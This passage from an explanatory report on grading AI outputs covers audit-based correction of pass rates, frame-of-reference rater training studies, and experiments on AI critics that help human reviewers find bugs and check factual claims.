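It is often better to sample from the answers that graders passed and those they failed. In the first example, about 86% of the passed answers and 18% of the failed ones would turn out to be right, so

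p = 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.18 ≈ 0.73

With 100 audited answers from each group, the interval is about ±6 points, compared with ±7 for the first method at the same audit size. This design also guarantees that the audit covers the model in question. But the 86% and 18% apply only to this batch, because they depend on how many of its answers were right. The graders' own error rates can carry over to another batch from the same model if the kind of questions and the graders' habits stay the same.

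Latent class models can also estimate error rates, but without an audit, the estimates depend on assumptions about how the graders' mistakes are related.

### Training raters with scored examples

Correcting the totals does not stop raters from making the same mistakes. The best-supported way to make raters more accurate is *frame-of-reference training*, which teaches them what each score means by showing them work that experts have scored. According to Raczynski, a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt combined 29 studies of rater training and found that this method had a large positive effect on accuracy. Most of those studies concerned ratings of job performance, so the effect may differ for essays or AI answers. In Pulakos's experiment, described earlier, this kind of training also worked better than warnings about rating errors.

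Even a little information about the standard can help. Cronbach describes an experiment by Lorge and Diamond in which people estimated how many test-takers would pass various ability questions. The best judges' estimates correlated 0.73 on average with the real pass rates, and the worst judges' estimates 0.56. After the researchers told the judges how difficult a few of the questions were, the worst judges improved to 0.73 and the best to 0.77. A general shift toward higher or lower estimates wouldn't change a correlation, so the worst judges must also have become better at telling the questions apart.

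Raczynski compared two ways of delivering the training. He randomly assigned 66 experienced essay raters to six groups, three collaborative and three self-paced. All the raters studied the same annotated examples, 18 each for ideas, organisation, style and conventions (grammar and mechanics), and practised on ten more essays. Raters in the collaborative groups discussed the examples with a trainer and each other, while self-paced raters worked alone and met individually with a trainer twice. Four people dropped out, and the other 62 scored the same 50 essays from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities.

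The raters matched the experts' agreed score on about 71% of essays for ideas, 76% for organisation, and 73% for style and conventions. More than 99% of the raters' scores were within one point of the experts' scores. Both groups averaged about 3 for each quality, so the raters can't have shared a large constant bias relative to these experts.

The two methods produced similar accuracy, so Raczynski concludes that the cheaper self-paced method was equally effective. That is a reasonable basis for choosing it, but the trial doesn't show the methods are exactly equal. For ideas, the data are compatible with a difference of about four percentage points in either direction. For conventions, collaborative training was more accurate, at 75% to 71%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Raczynski discounts this difference because it was no longer significant in a better-fitting model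 that allowed for disagreement between the experts. But the estimated advantage barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.17 logits, and it lost significance mainly because the estimate became less precise.

The trial also can't show how much either method improved accuracy, because every rater had some training. Both groups had matched experts on 64.7% of check essays in the earlier test, but that test used different essays, and Raczynski had chosen the new ones partly because they were clear.

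Training doesn't always remove systematic differences between raters. Raczynski describes a 1998 study by Weigle in which 16 essay raters became more self-consistent after training but still differed in severity. In the study of empathic replies, crowd workers were still more generous than the experts after brief training. Because trainees can learn the experts' mistakes from scored examples, their ratings need to be checked against a standard set by someone other than their trainers.

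### More time, better evidence and AI critiques

Raters can't apply even a good standard if they don't have time to read the work, as in the reading task used by Wen and colleagues. Allowing 15 minutes instead of three for each of the 250 answers would increase the time needed for one set of verdicts from 12.5 hours to 62.5. The experiment didn't test whether the longer limit would have prevented the errors. Raters may also use the extra time to become more confident in a first impression, so an organisation should try the longer limit on reference items before adopting it everywhere.

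Access to evidence probably helps graders more than extra time alone. A grader who can open a cited study can discover that it doesn't support the claim, while one who sees only the answer has to rely on how plausible it sounds. For code, a thorough set of tests can replace much of the judgement. The evaluators in the programming task had to write their own tests, and would probably have gained more from a thorough set than from another ten minutes. Tests can also be wrong, as the audits of SWE-bench showed, so someone has to check them.

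An AI system can help by pointing out possible mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, tested a model trained to criticise code in 2024. People had planted some of the bugs. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

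In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI assistant helped raters judge more accurately whether AI outputs were factually correct. But the raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. The suggested labels in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues carried a similar risk of over-reliance.

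Results from 2026 suggest that AI reviewers can find mistakes that experts missed, as in the review of FrontierMath. AI review can also save labour. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents working with a human researcher reached an estimate fairly close to the one engineers reached with five people on each task.

How much critiques help depends on how people use them. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and graders without help pass 95% of the right ones and fail 60% of the wrong ones, for 88 correct verdicts in total. An AI critic then objects to 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. If experts judge all 34 of those answers correctly and pass the rest, they reach 98 correct verdicts while examining only about a third of the answers. If the graders accept every objection and pass the rest, they reach 82, fewer than the 88 they reached without the critic.

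An organisation can find out which of these is happening by planting false critiques, much as *EduPanel* planted altered scores. If graders then fail sound answers because of the false critiques, they are accepting critiques without checking them.
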